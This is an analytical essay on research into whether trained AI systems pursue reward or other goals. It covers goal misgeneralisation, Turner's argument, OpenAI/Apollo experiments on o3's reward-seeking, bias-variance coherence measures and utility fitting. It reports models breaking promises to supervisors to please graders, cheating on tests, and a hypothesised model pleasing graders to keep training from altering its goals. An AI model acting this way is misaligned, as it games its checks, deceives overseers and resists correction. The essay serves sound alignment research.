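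D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest illustration is a model of an epidemic, in which cases at first grow at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. To take invented numbers, infection and recovery rates of 0.5 and 0.3 a day give growth of 0.2 a day, and so do rates of 0.3 and 0.1. Both pairs fit the first few weeks equally well, but in the standard model the first epidemic eventually infects about 68% of people and the second about 94%.

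The same pattern appeared in networks for recognising images, reading medical scans and processing language. For example, networks that detected eye disease in photographs of the retina performed about equally well on types of camera included in the training data, but their performance varied more on a type that was not.

The networks in these cases made mistakes, and it would be a stretch to say that they pursued other goals. An agent in the platform game CoinRun is a better candidate for having pursued a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded the agent for collecting a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It was still skilled at the game, jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters on the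 way. In every training level, the goals "get the coin" and "get to the end" would have led to the same behaviour.

Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. That fixes this ambiguity, but somebody had to notice it first. The training levels may also fail to separate being a coin from having the coin's colour or shape.

Chance can have a much larger effect when a model's own judgement shapes its training. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on questions that were mostly about itself, and asked it to choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One ended up claiming to have feelings much as a person would, another wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another praised its own answers as worth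 full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project. Each run also in effect made up its own objective as it went along, so this isn't a case of one objective with many solutions.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect that can lead training runs to different outcomes even when the reward is fixed. The same effect occurs in an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it goes back with another of the same colour. After many draws the share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. The rule favours neither colour, yet a fifth of such urns end up at least 90% one colour. A network that has two equally rewarded strategies may likewise end up using mostly the one it happened to try first.

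### What reward does to a network

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes an assumption behind much of the field, the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. This gives reinforcement learning researchers their own reason to expect trained networks to seek what they were trained on, because if reward is the goal, it seems to follow that a well-trained agent will want reward.

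The AI researcher Alex Turner denies this. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from what reward does mechanically. Suppose that the park robot picks up a piece of litter with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is set by its weights and starts at 0, so that p is 0.5. A simple learning rule says that after the robot picks something up and gets a reward R, z rises by

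step size × R × (1 − p)

With a step size of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises z to 0.25 and p to 0.56, and a reward of 2 raises p to 0.62. The reward only sets the size of the change. The robot never receives the reward as an input, and the rule contains no instruction to value it.

Turner says that reward "chisels" habits of thought into a network. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin, training strengthens whatever was active in the network at the time, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button probably weren't active, so training doesn't strengthen them. Turner argues that if the robot later becomes clever enough to work out what the button does, it will already care about litter. It will then have a reason not to press the button itself, because it can foresee that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and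 leaves litter on the ground.

He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent that merely earns a lot of reward doesn't qualify.

Training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that always comes with reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when litter goes in the bin, training can't favour wanting reward over wanting litter in bins. He adds that evolution selected for genetic success without producing creatures that mainly want it.

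This is a good answer as long as graders reward an agent only when it does the task, but real graders make mistakes. If a program can pass its tests without doing what the user asked, an agent that cares about reward will sometimes get more of it than an agent that cares about the task, and training will then favour the reward-seeking agent. The essay's argument can't determine in advance how often this happens, because that depends on the training environment.

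Other replies concern the kind of learning. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" methods, which strengthen actions directly, as in the rule above. A "model-based" agent learns to predict the results of its actions, including the reward, and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it seeks reward by construction. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The two kinds of method also overlap, because model-free training can produce a network that plans, as it did in the box-pushing game Sokoban. It is still unclear whether such a network plans to get reward or to move boxes.

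The argument is harder to apply to language models. The park robot learns about reward only late in its training, but a language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the first step of reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen them. Turner admitted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case, and has since withdrawn the part of his argument that depended on the order of events. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce agents that care mainly about the reward signal.

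### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to find out whether a language model seeks reward, because a model that does what the grader rewards and a model that does what its developers want will behave identically whenever the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, made them disagree. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, did this in three steps:

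1. They wrote a large number of fictional news articles, academic papers and textbooks. According to these, the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

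One pair of preferences concerned two ways to build a list in the programming language Python, a loop or a more compact form called a comprehension. Suppose the first copy has read that the grader likes comprehensions and the user likes loops, and it uses comprehensions 80% of the time. The second copy has read the reverse and uses them 30% of the time. The "grader gap" is the difference, 50 percentage points. The gap would be negative if the copies followed the user's preference instead, and zero if they ignored both preferences.

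A single copy wouldn't be enough, because a model that has read about comprehensions may write more of them just because it has read about them, or because it predicts that users will like them too. Stating the preference in the prompt wouldn't work well either, because models often recognise the test. In one of the team's examples, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward it.

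The team applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for 14 coding tests and three matters of style. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everybody.

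A more serious test asked a model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then gave it a coding task that it could finish only with that tool. Here is how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
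| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. Before it read any of the documents, it broke the promise at a rate close to the 87% in the table. The earlier version also broke promises more often before reading either set of documents than afterwards, and the team suspects that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. That would affect the percentages, but it is less clear that it would affect the gaps between them.

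This is close to the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, by which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Here the researchers changed only what the model believed about those effects, and its behaviour changed accordingly. Neither a ball in a valley nor gradient descent has beliefs to change.

However, the results don't quite contradict Turner. A model that breaks its promise still finishes the task, so it hasn't had to choose between the task and the reward. One transcript comes closer to his test. A user asked for a random odd number, stray text showed that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. But the researchers hand-picked that example, and Turner's definition requires a model to make that choice reliably.

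A more charitable reading of the 87% is that a model may treat its grader as the best evidence of what its developers want. Similarly, an employee whose handbook demands honesty but whose bonus depends only on sales may conclude that the company really wants sales. Højmark and colleagues don't need to rule this reading out, because they define reward-seeking by how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, whatever the motive. But if developers explained that the grader was faulty, a model trying to do what they want might behave differently from one seeking a high score for its own sake.

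To check the method, the team tried it on models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. A cheating version of the open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had not learned to cheat as thoroughly. Reading a model's written reasoning would have been less reliable. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to suit the grader in 39–42%.

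### Why varied training might favour it

If the tendency grew during o3's training, something in the training must have favoured it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

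A rough count, much simpler than their mathematics, shows why. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over several kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which the model tries on 10% of its attempts at that kind. On 0.1% of attempts at any kind, it instead works out what the grader rewards. Both approaches always succeed, and every success strengthens the approach that produced it.

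| Kinds of task | Times training strengthens each trick | Times training strengthens thinking about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

The table covers only the start of training, before the model's habits change. With ten kinds of task, each trick gets much more practice than thinking about the grader does. With a thousand, each trick gets hardly any, while thinking about the grader gets as much as before. If the model started out thinking about graders a tenth as often, the two would get equal practice at 1,000 kinds of task instead of 100. *Physics of RL* (2026) found the same relation in a toy model. More variety can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

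The count assumes that a lesson about graders learned on one kind of task carries over completely to all the others. A comment on *Physics of RL* says, more carefully, that reward-seeking has the advantage if it transfers between tasks more easily than the local skills can be learned. Another comment points out that arithmetic also helps with many kinds of task but isn't reward-seeking.

"Do what the instructions ask" is as general a strategy as "do what the grader rewards", and a model that has learned to follow instructions starts out using the first far more often. Variety in training therefore favours pleasing the grader only when graders sometimes reward the wrong thing, because pleasing the grader then succeeds where following the instructions fails. Højmark and colleagues add that even a perfect grader wouldn't remove an existing tendency to please the grader, because a model that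 correctly guesses what the grader rewards gives training nothing to correct.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, as a reward-seeking model would, or by doing things that serve no goal.

They run a model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts. Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their own average:

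error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

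Researchers measured incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all well behind current models. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

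The length of the reasoning probably doesn't cause the incoherence. When the researchers allowed models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers also reduced incoherence, because averaging cancels scattered errors but not consistent ones. An agent that acts in the world usually can't do this, because it can't go back and take the same action 30 times.

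Coherence didn't increase steadily with model size. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion weights, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones, though the trend on hard questions was very noisy.

These results are harder to interpret because the measure counts rare errors as incoherent even if they are all alike. With squared error, a model that makes a single kind of mistake with probability e has an incoherence of 1 − e. For example, a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time and makes exactly the same mistake the other 10% has an incoherence of 0.9. If keeping the promise is the right answer, the late copy of o3 that broke it 87% of the time has an incoherence of 0.13, and the late copy that broke it 9% of the time has an incoherence of 0.91. Yet Højmark and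 colleagues explain both in the same way, by saying that the model does what it thinks the grader rewards. Hägele and colleagues mostly use a different measure of error, based on probabilities, but they report similar results with squared error.

When a model's error-incoherence is high, its failures are hard to predict from the question alone. The model may still have a goal, just as a good archer whose misses are scattered still has a target.

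### Teaching a network to go downhill

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser was a hand-written program that descended bowl-shaped functions of several variables, about 50 times as sharply curved in one direction as in another. It started from many random points and always took steps of the same length in the steepest downhill direction. Transformers of different sizes learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, with both written out as digits. The researchers then had each network descend without the program, feeding its predicted position back in as its next input.

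The share of the error due to variance grew with every step. Bigger networks ended closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over a long series of actions.

This result will appeal to anyone who wants to separate having a goal from being good at reaching it, but some of it may come from the teacher. A program whose steps never get shorter can't settle at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. In one dimension, with steps of length 1, a program that lands 0.3 from the lowest point will jump to 0.7 on the other side and keep jumping between the two positions. Runs from different starts would end on different sides, so even a perfect imitator's results would scatter around the lowest point, with an average close to it, and nearly all its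 remaining error would be variance.

It is also unclear whether the networks learned an objective at all. They learned which step follows from which position, and a network could do that without representing the bottom of the bowl.

### How rare are optimisers?

Hägele and colleagues explain why coherence might be hard to achieve with an argument about dynamical systems, systems whose present state determines how they change. A language model is one, since each word it produces affects the next. They say that the systems that optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means roughly that a system picked at random would practically never be one of them, just as a random number between 0 and 1 is practically never exactly 0.5.

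Whether optimisers are rare depends on what counts as an optimiser. Suppose a point at (x, y) has horizontal speed ax + by and vertical speed cx + dy. With ordinary distance, this system can follow steepest descent on some function only if b and c are equal. That practically never happens when all four numbers are picked at random, so optimisers are rare if they must follow steepest descent. But perhaps it's enough for the system to always lower a given loss, such as x² + y². When a and d are both −1, it does so whenever b + c lies between −2 and 2. Well inside that range, the system still lowers the loss if all four numbers change slightly, so systems like this are a sizeable share of the total.

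A bigger problem is that training doesn't pick networks at random. Programs that play Go well or write grammatical English are a tiny share of all possible programs, but training finds both. The rarity of optimisers would matter only if training had no tendency to move towards them. Reinforcement learning on long tasks plausibly has that tendency, because an agent that keeps pursuing the same result will finish more of the tasks.

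Hägele and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than the phrase "measure zero" suggests. They say we shouldn't expect AI systems to act as optimisers without considerable effort, or expect that behaviour to be easier to train than other properties. That seems reasonable, but AI companies are making a considerable effort to train systems that finish long tasks.

They also divide bias into two parts that match Hubinger and colleagues' two gaps: the average difference between what the model does and its training objective, and the difference between the training objective and what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tests, where the right answers were clear. They worry that it would come to dominate where the objective is badly specified, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error but not this one. The o3 results fit that worry better than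 they fit the picture of a hot mess.

### Preferences on a single scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that language models' preferences were more orderly than one might expect from an incoherent system. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, repeating the questions and swapping the order of the options. They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices by giving each outcome an average value and some random variation. The further one outcome's average is above another's, the more often a model should choose it. For example, if three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the first over the second 76% of the time and the first over the third 92% of the time.

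Such functions fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, like those of the person who keeps paying to swap fruit. A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, while the utility function uses only 1,000 numbers, so if it predicts most of the choices, it captures a real pattern in Dennett's sense rather than just restating them. The utility function could also have failed to fit, unlike Shah's function, which gives a point for whatever a system does.

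Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued the lives of people from some countries several times as highly as those of people from others. Critics questioned whether forced choices can reveal such values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) showed that small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change a model's apparent values, and that much of the preference between nationalities disappeared when models could say they had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues do count a model that always picks the first option as indifferent, since swapping the order means it picks each outcome half the time. But a slight lean in a forced choice doesn't show that a model cares about the outcome.

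Another difficulty is that this evidence consists of answers to questions about outcomes. A person can rank 500 holiday destinations consistently without ever planning a trip. Before treating the fitted function as a goal, one would want to see a model give something up to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, in a task where nobody has asked about its preferences.

### One goal or many

Consistent preferences can cover hundreds of outcomes, so they don't amount to one overriding goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) allows motivations as small as wanting every opening bracket in code to have a closing one. It treats motivations only as a way to predict what a model will do, and holds that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behaviour gets that pattern selected. A network with thousands of such motivations could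 do very well in training without any of them being its goal.

A single goal describes a network better when training pushed it in one direction throughout. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the party each copy was trained to flatter every time. "Run to the end of the level" also predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour well, including in levels unlike those it trained on. The agent might still only have a habit of moving right, and testing it on a level that ends on the left would show whether it does.

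A description of a general-purpose language model's goals may be right in one setting and wrong in another. The paper on o3 treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. In ordinary conversation, a model might rely on rules of thumb about what pleases people, and it might reason about graders only on tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning. The description "it wants reward" would then predict the model's behaviour on coding tasks but be almost useless for predicting how it responds to a request for a recipe.

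Even where the description fits, it may name the wrong goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that several similar motivations are at least as likely as reward-seeking. For instance, a model might value reward for its own sake, or it might please its graders to keep training from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' test gives the same result for both as long as a grader is present. The two models would behave differently once they believed that graders could no longer affect anything they cared about, because the second would then have no reason to go on pleasing them.
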